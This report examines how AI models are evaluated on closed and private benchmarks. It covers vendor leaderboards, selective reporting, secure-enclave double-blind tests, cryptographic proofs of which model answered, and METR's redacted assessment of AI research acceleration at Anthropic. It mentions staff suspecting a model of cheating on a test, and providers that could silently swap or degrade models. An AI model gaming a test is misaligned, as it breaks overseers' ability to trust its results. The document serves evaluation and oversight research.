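Tencent instead studied what kinds of requests its users make, then built tasks in similar proportions from open-source code and invented business scenarios, without using the real work itself. Anyone can download the tasks, tests and solutions, but the published materials don't include the usage statistics, so outsiders have to trust Tencent about the proportions. Tencent also sells CodeBuddy, one of the two coding agents it used in the tests. Making the benchmark open also made it somewhat less realistic, because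 46 of the 80 coding tasks aren't based on an original code change.

Cursor's leaderboard has repeatedly ranked rivals' models above its own, which its defenders can cite as evidence that the company isn't rigging the test. Composer 2 came second to GPT-5.4 in March. Composer 2.5 was 34th of 53 entries on version 3.2 and 73rd of 81 on version 4.0, counting each effort setting as an entry.

When a vendor's model loses on the vendor's own test, that is good evidence against crude rigging, but the model can still have an unfair advantage. A better check is to compare the gap between two models on the vendor's test with the gap on other tests. In March, Cursor's Composer 2 trailed GPT-5.4 by 2.6 points on CursorBench, 3.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 4.8 on Terminal-Bench. It led Opus 4.6 by 3.1 points on CursorBench but trailed it by 2.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Any unfair advantage on CursorBench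 was therefore probably no more than a few points.

The evidence for an advantage is somewhat stronger for the next model, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat Composer 2.5 on several independent benchmarks, but that Composer 2.5 came out ahead on CursorBench when every model used its default settings. The ranking depends on those settings. On CursorBench 3.2, Composer 2.5 scored 56.1%, above GPT-5.5 at medium effort (53.8%) but below it at high effort (58.4%).

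Cursor could unintentionally give its own models an advantage on CursorBench. It chose the base model for Composer 2 partly by how well candidates predicted Cursor's codebase, which is also a source of CursorBench tasks. It trained the model in the same software that it uses for the test. It also tracked CursorBench results during training, so the test could influence decisions about the model. Rivals' models had none of these advantages. A good fit between model and software helps Cursor's customers, but it biases the scores as estimates of general coding ability.

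A company that uses a private test to choose its own tools also has good reason to want accurate scores, since a flattering test would lead it to a worse product. Anthropic reports that when Fable 5 scored 72.9%, Cursor's staff suspected cheating and read the model's reasoning on the hardest tasks before accepting the result. But Cursor also uses the scores to sell Composer, and needing accurate results internally doesn't oblige it to publish all of them. Composer doesn't need the top score either, because the sales argument is that it's nearly as good for much less money. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task on version 3.2, compared with $17.32 for Fable 5 at maximum effort.

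Anthropic called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model, although Anthropic had just come first on the test. That neutrality has since become harder to defend. In June 2026 SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, moved ahead with a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. The rankings show no obvious sign of favoritism so far, with the highest Grok entry on version 4.1 in 22nd place.

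### Choosing which results to publish

Accurate scores can still mislead if a company publishes only the favorable ones. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 12 private tests, each with a standard error of 3 points on the difference in scores. If the developer reports only its four best results, its model will appear to lead by about 3 points on average.

Companies can also choose the settings for the tests they report. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers publish launch scores with very little information about the software, prompts and sampling behind them. Marie writes that the published numbers made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better at agentic coding than GPT-6 and far better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On CursorBench 4.0, however, Fable 5.1 scored 51.8% at maximum effort and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 41.6%. The tests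 measure different things, but someone who read only the launch announcements would have ranked these two models the other way round. A closed test run by another company can therefore be a useful check on developers' own claims.

Cursor reports most models at several effort levels, with the average cost of each, which makes it harder to hide an unflattering setting. It is less open about which models it leaves out. The 4.1 board omits Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, which had done badly on 4.0. It also omits GPT-6 models. *This Week in AI*, a newsletter from the software agency NerdHeadz, says OpenAI has cut off Cursor's access, which may be why. Cursor states no rule for adding and removing models, so readers can't tell whether it left a model out by choice or because it lacked access.

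These omissions carry over when others republish the scores. Epoch AI copies CursorBench scores from Cursor's public leaderboard into its own benchmark data. An analyst who downloads that data gets the scores without the tasks and, without knowing about the version changes, could mistake a lower score on a harder version of the test for a sign of a weaker model.

### What a closed test should disclose

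A company could make its scores much more useful without publishing any of the tasks. The table lists the minimum that readers need and what Cursor's leaderboard provides.

| Disclosure | Why readers need it | Cursor's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks, by type | To estimate uncertainty and reweight the results | Types of task, but no counts |
| Sampling rule | To judge which work the test leaves out | "Real Cursor sessions," without a selection rule |
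| Error bars | To tell a real difference from chance | A warning that small differences may mean nothing |
| Grader's agreement with experts | To know how often the grader is wrong | None |
| Change log with anchor scores | To follow progress across versions | A list of changes, but no anchor scores |
| Third-party check | To confirm that the rest is true | None |

The number of tasks matters most because it takes almost no effort to publish and lets readers estimate a score's margin of error. At a score of 65%, that margin is about 9 points for a test of 100 tasks and 4 points for one of 500. The top 14 entries on Cursor's 4.1 board are within 10 points of each other, so without the number of tasks, readers can't tell how much of the ranking is reliable.

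*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) comes closer to this standard. It introduces PACE-Bench, which tests coding agents on 43 product requests from large companies' codebases and checks their work against 750 expert-reviewed criteria. The best of 11 systems fully delivered 6 of the 43 requests (14.0%). Because the number of tasks is public, readers can calculate that the true rate for similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%.

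The automatic grader for PACE-Bench agreed with the experts on 95.2% of individual criteria, but each request has about 17 criteria. If the grader wrongly rejected 4.8% of the criteria that a solution met, and its errors were independent, a perfect solution would pass all 17 only about 43% of the time. Errors probably cluster, and some favor the model, so the real effect may be much smaller. A company should therefore report agreement on whole tasks as well as on individual criteria.

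Publishing a parallel test built from open-source code would let outsiders examine the method behind a private one. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) does this for agents that review code for bugs. It uses the same process to build a public benchmark and 800 private tasks from two companywide codebases. Outsiders can check the public part for faulty tasks and grading errors, and any they find are likely to occur in the private part too. They still can't tell how well the method works on codebases as large as the private ones, which average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public ones.

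To verify a company's private tasks, someone outside the company has to see at least some of them. An auditor could draw 50 at random, check their requests and grades, and confirm the task counts and the list of models tested. If none of the 50 had a serious fault, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all the tasks did. The auditor would have to choose the sample, because 50 tasks chosen by the company would prove little about the rest.

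## Testing a secret model on secret tasks

Many task owners won't let even an auditor read their private tasks. If the developer is also keeping its model secret, neither side can run the test alone. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Let P be the information a party wants to keep private and R the information it requires from the other party, with m for the model's owner and e for the evaluator. The problem is mutual when both of these overlaps contain something:

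Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅

An evaluator needs to know exactly which version of the model it tested. A developer may prefer to keep that vague, since it could then submit one version for testing and sell another. The developer doesn't need to see the test items, but it wants to be sure the evaluator isn't misusing the model. The easiest way to check is to watch what the evaluator sends, which would reveal the items.

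Most outside evaluators test models on the developer's servers, where the developer can see every request. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that the data was not kept. The makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one.

### Four ways to run the test

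In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the overhead of different protection methods. They built a platform on which a model owner and a dataset owner can agree on a protection method, then ran the same public models and datasets under three of these methods.

Both sides can give their material to a trusted third party, which runs the test normally. This needs no special technology, but the third party could leak both secrets, and developers may not want to give up control of the process. Alternatively, the test can run in a secure enclave, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory so the machine's operator can't read it.

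In encrypted multi-party computation, each side keeps its data on its own machine and the two machines compute the result together. One common technique splits every secret number into random shares. To hide the number 12, its owner might pick 7,310 at random, keep it, and send the other machine 12 − 7,310 = −7,298. In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so the share the other machine receives reveals nothing about the 12. The machines can add hidden numbers by each adding its own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model does billions of multiplications for each word.

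Those messages make the method slow. At the speeds that Rajore and colleagues measured, running Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on a test of 5,153 items would take about 4.5 minutes with a trusted third party, 4.6 minutes in an enclave and 17.6 hours with encrypted computation, in which the two machines would exchange about 39 gigabytes per item. Rajore and colleagues call this tractable, which is fair for short questions and small models. But their items were only about 100 tokens long, and at the same rate an agent that processed a million tokens would need 34 hours and nearly 400 terabytes of traffic, even with a model far smaller than today's best.

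A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer can use one to prove that a certain set of weights produced a certain answer, while keeping the weights secret. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that does this for a model with 400 billion parameters. But the developer still runs the model and reads the prompt, so the proof doesn't keep the test secret from the developer.

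| Method | What the two sides must rely on | Extra computing cost | Largest model in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | The third party's honesty and security | Almost none | Any model it can host |
| Secure enclave | The chip maker, the cloud provider and the software in the enclave | About 1% for Llama 2 | A small commercial model on one GPU |
| Encrypted computation | Cryptography and, in the fastest systems, both sides following the protocol | About 230 times the running time for Llama 2 | 7 billion parameters |
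| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptography for the model's identity, but the developer's word that it won't misuse the tasks | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 400 billion parameters |

Another drawback of encrypted computation for developers is that both sides normally have to know the model's architecture, whereas an enclave can hide it. For large models and secret tasks, enclaves are currently the only affordable option that requires less trust than a third party.

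### An enclave test from start to finish

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how to use an enclave for a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer never sees the test items and the evaluator never sees the model's weights. The method depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signatures. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.

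A test then goes through these steps:

1. **Mock interfaces.** The developer provides a fake model that accepts the same inputs as the real one and returns the same kind of output. The evaluator uses it to write and debug the test code.
2. **Measurement.** One side starts the enclave and pays for it. As each layer of software loads, the enclave calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
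3. **Attestation.** The chip signs a report of these hashes, which states what software the enclave is running. Each side checks the signature, confirms that the report is new, and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
4. **Upload.** The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the test items, both through encrypted connections that only this enclave can read.
5. **Approval of code.** Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
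6. **Release of results.** The enclave runs the test and sends the agreed output, usually aggregate scores, to the agreed recipients.
7. **Shutdown.** The enclave closes and the chip destroys the temporary key.

The hashes are informative only if outsiders can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same values. Otherwise they can tell that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. If the builds are reproducible, a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

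Reviewing the code is also difficult because either side's code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only operations from an approved list. For example, adding two arrays of numbers is safe because it can't send data out of the enclave.

Even a perfect setup requires trusting the cloud provider and the chip maker not to work together to break the protection. Nobody outside the chip maker can inspect its lowest-level software. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from earlier enclaves, for instance by exploiting side effects of how a processor handles data.

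### The pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on data its users can't see, tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test of GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. With everyone on the same call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally hide.

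Both the model and the data were stand-ins, so the trial didn't show that two organizations would risk real secrets. That happened in 2026, when Google DeepMind let an outside evaluator test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, in an enclave on Google's cloud. The evaluator, AVERI, is a research institute that works on auditing AI. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them.

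In a separate test, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues (2026) report no scores for either test, so their paper is evidence about the procedure, not the model.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced on behalf of Google DeepMind that Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. The technical paper acknowledges several limits to that guarantee:

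- Some of Gemini's code wasn't available in open-source libraries, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to approved operations. It knew this and accepted the arrangement.
- The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because each one requires a private signing key.
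- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google was therefore the model's developer, the cloud provider and the verifier. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud provider would need the chip maker's help to read the data. Here, Google also supplied code that AVERI couldn't read and vouched for the enclave that ran it. The setup probably protected well against accidents, such as test prompts ending up in logs that later become training data. It protected much less well against deliberate spying by Google, although there's no sign that Google attempted any.

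A future test could separate these roles. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, which neither side owned. *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) lists an Intel service that can independently check attestations on the platform Google used.

Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing. This is consistent with the 2024 trial, in which people's decisions took about 96% of the time even though the trial involved no secrets. Reusing the same contracts and approved code for many tests would help more than making enclaves faster.

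### From short prompts to a merger model

The bank's merger task would need a stronger model than Flash Lite, software tools, a large folder of files, hours or days of running time, and an expert to grade the result. The size of the model is mainly an engineering problem. Flash Lite ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold its weights. Splitting a model across many GPUs also creates a new risk, because the timing of messages between them could reveal how the model works.

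Tools are a harder problem. A list of approved operations works for code that only does arithmetic, but an agent building a merger model has to open files, run commands and write new programs that nobody can review in advance. The enclave would have to block all outside connections instead, so the agent couldn't look up a share price or ask a colleague for a missing contract. The bank could supply saved copies of web pages and databases, but it would have to guess what the agent might need.

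Secrecy also makes technical failures harder to fix. GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 25 points when the evaluator switched to OpenAI's own coding software. If a poor setup spoiled a run on the merger task, the developer couldn't read the logs to find out why, because they would contain the bank's files. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it could have helped the auditors in an early outside audit find more if it had known their methods. A practice run on an invented merger would catch some of these problems before the sealed test.

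Experts could do the grading, as AVERI's staff did for Gemini's answers. But the finished merger model would contain confidential client information, so the graders would probably have to work for the bank or sign its confidentiality agreements. The developer would then receive a grade it couldn't check or dispute. If the bank entered only a few deals, the score would also have a very wide margin of error.

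If engineers overcome these obstacles, enclaves could greatly reduce selection bias. In the earlier example of a firm with 100 tasks, the model scored 0.81 on the 27 tasks the firm was willing to share, although its true average was 0.67. With an enclave, the firm could enter 27 tasks chosen at random, because no outsider would see them. The expected score would then be 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.09. The firm would still have to pay someone to prepare the hard tasks, so it might leave some of them out.

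An enclave could also stop a developer from secretly testing many variants. The two sides could approve a program that counts every variant the developer enters and publishes the total with the score. The program could follow the rules of Thresholdout or the Ladder. Attestation would show that the approved program was the one that ran.

The US government is studying these methods too. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces a joint project on testing AI when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. One aim is to measure how AI affects workers' productivity, which would require tasks much more like the bank's than like safety prompts.

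### Sending the model to the data

The closest precedent for testing on proprietary work comes from hospitals, which can't freely share patients' scans. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that sends the model to the hospital instead. Each hospital converts its scans to a common format, downloads the model and runs it on a machine the hospital controls. The machine doesn't need a network connection during the test, and the hospital sends back only the performance figures.

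In a competition to outline brain tumors on scans, MedPerf tested 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. MLCommons, which runs the platform, reported that 51 institutions had joined a follow-up study by August 2024. This is a far larger test on private data than either Gemini pilot.

A model's score can depend heavily on whose private data it is tested on. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that one model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. A benchmark built only from the first institution's scans would have greatly overstated the model's accuracy at the second. A version for banks should therefore publish the range of scores across banks as well as the average.

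Until recently, MedPerf protected the data much better than the model, because a hospital received a copy of the model it was testing. This posed a modest risk to academic models, but no frontier developer would send its weights to 32 banks. In August 2026, MLCommons and Google introduced a version that runs in enclaves, so that hospitals can't see the model's code and the model's owner can't see the scans.

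Hospital tasks are also easier to standardize, because hospitals produce similar scans and a program can compare a model's outline of a tumor with an expert's. Even so, *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) rates MedPerf as only partly successful at making data from different sites compatible. In the early studies, administrators had to check by hand whether each model suited each dataset. Banks may organize their deal files in completely different ways, and they have no equivalent of the expert's outline. A MedPerf for banks would probably have to start with narrow jobs that have checkable answers, such as extracting terms from loan contracts.

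### Proving which model answered

A model that does well in an enclave may not be the one customers get. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways for a provider to save money without telling customers, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely or cutting the model's reasoning short.

Providers may also change a model's behavior for other reasons. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic said in its Fable system card that it would silently degrade the model's behavior if a classifier detected someone using the model to develop frontier language models. Such a policy could make a model look worse at AI research when outsiders test it than it is for the developer's own staff.

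*Sable* (2026) names four kinds of evidence about which model produced an answer: trusted hardware, other parties repeating the computation, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proofs. Most evaluators of secret models can't repeat the computation because they don't have the weights. Fingerprints need only the model's answers, but *AgentProv* (2026) warns that tests based on text work poorly for agents, because many services discard the text when a model uses a tool. A provider's added instructions can also change the text enough that an honest provider fails the test.

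Cryptographic proofs have become much more practical. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and several other institutions, presents FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint and prevents it from changing them later. Each answer then comes with a proof that those weights produced it, which anyone can check without seeing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, notes that an evaluator could use this to confirm that it is testing the model the public gets.

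Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. One H100 GPU handled about 110 tokens a second, so a request of 1,024 tokens took roughly 9 seconds to prove. The proof was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares these times with those of an earlier system, which needed 14.3 hours to produce a proof for 1,000 tokens and 17.7 hours to check it. The earlier system ran on different hardware and its task was somewhat different.

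Proofs for long tasks still take a lot of time and storage. If both grew in proportion to task length, proving a million-token agent run would take one GPU about 2.5 hours and produce 18 gigabytes of proofs, which would take more than 4 hours to check. An evaluator could avoid most of this work by checking a random sample of answers. If a provider used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. This works only if the provider can't predict which answers the evaluator will check.

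*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that further cuts the time required, from minutes to milliseconds, by checking only a few randomly chosen steps of the computation. The method relies on different models leaving clearly different traces, so it is probably better at catching a switch to another model than a slight change to the same one.

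Computer arithmetic makes it difficult to prove exactly what a model computed. Processors round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference can change one word the model chooses and then everything after it. A proof system can avoid this by using simplified arithmetic, but its proofs then describe a slightly different computation from the one run for customers.

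FlashProve is also only a prototype. Anthropic's team verified FlashProve's main security guarantees in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But as Pogorelec reports, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. A proof of the weights alone also wouldn't rule out the kind of degraded behavior that Anthropic disclosed for Fable. The proof would have to cover the full prompt and settings too, because the provider could have added instructions or reduced the reasoning budget.

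### Whether the tasks are any good

Enclaves and proofs can show that a certain program ran on certain data, but not that the data made a good test. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken, and running them in an enclave would have produced the same misleading scores with a valid attestation. These methods also can't show that the grading was sound, that the developer never trained on similar tasks, or that the tested model performed as well as it could.

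Rajore and colleagues extend the kind of random audit described in the previous section to protect against a dishonest owner. The owner first gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment to every item, which hides the item but prevents the owner from changing it later. The auditor then chooses items at random for the owner to reveal. The enclave can check that the test uses the committed items, so the owner can't show the auditor a good benchmark and run a bad one.

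The audit works best for large benchmarks. An investment bank with 20 suitable deals would have to open all of its boxes to give the auditor much confidence, and checking a single merger model could take days.

Random checks also can't reveal which deals the bank left out before it locked the boxes. The bank could instead commit to a list of every merger it advised on in a given year and let the auditor choose which ones become test tasks. The auditor could check the list against public records of announced deals. The bank could much more easily leave out deals that fell through before they were announced, and those may include some of the hardest work.

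## Outside evaluators under confidentiality terms

Under a confidentiality agreement, an outside evaluator can read a company's files, question its staff and publish a conclusion, while the public sees only the evidence the company allows. An evaluator working inside the bank could notice a missing deal that an enclave would not reveal. This arrangement needs no special hardware, but readers have to trust the evaluator's honesty and judgment.

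METR used this approach to study AI research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considers whether Anthropic is improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up comes from AI helping with the research.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. The team's time adds up to a little over half a year of work for one person.

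METR's team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, and figures for computing power, headcount and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research and its forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Its conclusions therefore depend on Anthropic's measurements, and any error in those would carry through to METR's estimates.

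Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on the question. Dropping it probably has little effect on the estimate of speed, but it means Anthropic controlled part of the study's scope as well as what METR could publish.

One of the most useful facts was the date when most Anthropic employees got access to a model, which outsiders can't learn from product launches. If a developer finishes two models four months apart but releases the first after one month and the second after three, outsiders see a six-month gap, and progress looks a third slower than it is.

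### How the index turns scores into a rate

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes rely on item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and tests on one scale, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In its common form:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values of all three that best fit the known scores.

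For example, if an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a new one has a difficulty of 150, both with a = 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on the old one and 50% on the new one. A model with a capability of 160 should score 95% and 73%. Scores from models tested on both benchmarks link the two, so the index can be used to estimate a model's capability even if it was tested on only one.

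AECI scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's public scores. *Epoch AI* explains that this is because few results link Anthropic's private benchmarks to the public data, which covers most of the roughly 300 models.

In an earlier analysis, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic found that its best models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. That trend was based on eight models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the trend line, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate.

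METR had access to newer models, including unreleased ones. It found that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and how to analyze them. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

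One of those choices is an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. It matters more as benchmarks become saturated, and METR notes that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's. On the old benchmark in the example, the formula converts a rise from 95% to 97% into a gain of 5 capability points, but a different assumption about the hardest items would give a different gain. Five points would be nearly five months of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate, yet correcting a few errors in an answer key could raise the score by the same amount.

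Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own trend may be the better guide to real ability. The two estimates also measure somewhat different things, since a company catching up with its rivals can improve faster than the field.

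The comparison period is also unusual. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best public scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, a month after METR's comparison period begins. METR therefore estimated an acceleration relative to a period when the field was already progressing quickly. But Brinsa points out that Anthropic's own progress may have been relatively slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later change.

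Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. The conclusion relies partly on evidence the public can't see, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. METR is uncertain how this progress relates to broader real-world ability, so the finding is weak evidence about work like the bank's merger model.

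### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of improvement rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI's contribution, the rate would be 1.2, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2).

The 80% is based partly on ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It believes factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

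The interviews provide some direct evidence, but it is mixed. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it wouldn't mean that Anthropic as a whole moved 12 times faster. If half the time on a project went to waiting for training runs, and AI made everything else 12 times faster, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times faster.

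METR also found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life." So far, the speed-up seems to come mainly from people working faster with AI.

The 80% figure is a judgment that no outsider can recalculate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. The team is therefore less likely to have read its own expectations into ambiguous evidence, but this doesn't make the estimate more precise.

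### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

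A table in the assessment separates the important evidence METR could discuss from the important evidence it couldn't. The undisclosed evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers learn that METR examined this evidence and considered it important, but not what it showed. METR adds that it couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

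The redactions affect some conclusions much more than others. Readers can follow the argument from AECI scores in some detail. But Mowshowitz also lists as a central finding that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Any estimate of how long the speed-up will last depends heavily on that claim, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

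METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because two honest experts could read the same evidence and disagree. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had explained the problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra accepts that outside scientists have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' scientific judgment. Publishing the evidence would also help people tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

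Anthropic says the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's argument has some force, because if AI progress is dangerously fast, as its chief executive argued in September, publishing research methods could make the problem worse. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove.

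The conclusion also suits Anthropic in some ways. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Investors may see rapid improvement as a strength. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish the finding may therefore be less reassuring than it seems, even though a company might be expected to hide evidence of dangerous acceleration.

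A committee of the UK's House of Commons has asked to see the missing evidence. Replying for Anthropic on December 4, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to provide the unredacted report. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, responded the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that good reasons not to publish the material don't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He also saw the refusal as a sign that companies are putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

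Byrne's distinction is a good one, since a committee could read the report without revealing anything to rivals. The committee would need technical advisers to judge ambiguous evidence, though, and everyone else would still depend on other people's conclusions.

### The August risk report in two versions

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR read both the public and private versions of the August 2026 report, so readers can see from its review how much a public summary can leave out.

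In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." According to Brinsa, the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two."

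METR's criticism is fair. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but it would have been equally accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. Publishing "just below 2, and possibly above" would have revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic could redact METR's review, yet the 1.97 figure is now public, so it evidently wasn't too sensitive to share by November.

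According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August statement compared the speed of research with and without AI. METR's later estimate of 1.9 instead compares two periods, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed between them. So AI could be speeding up research by less than a factor of 2 even if Anthropic's overall rate of progress has doubled.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

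In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the public version of the company's report moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst parts. An evaluator with access to both the public and confidential versions can check for such omissions, at least in the sections it reviews.

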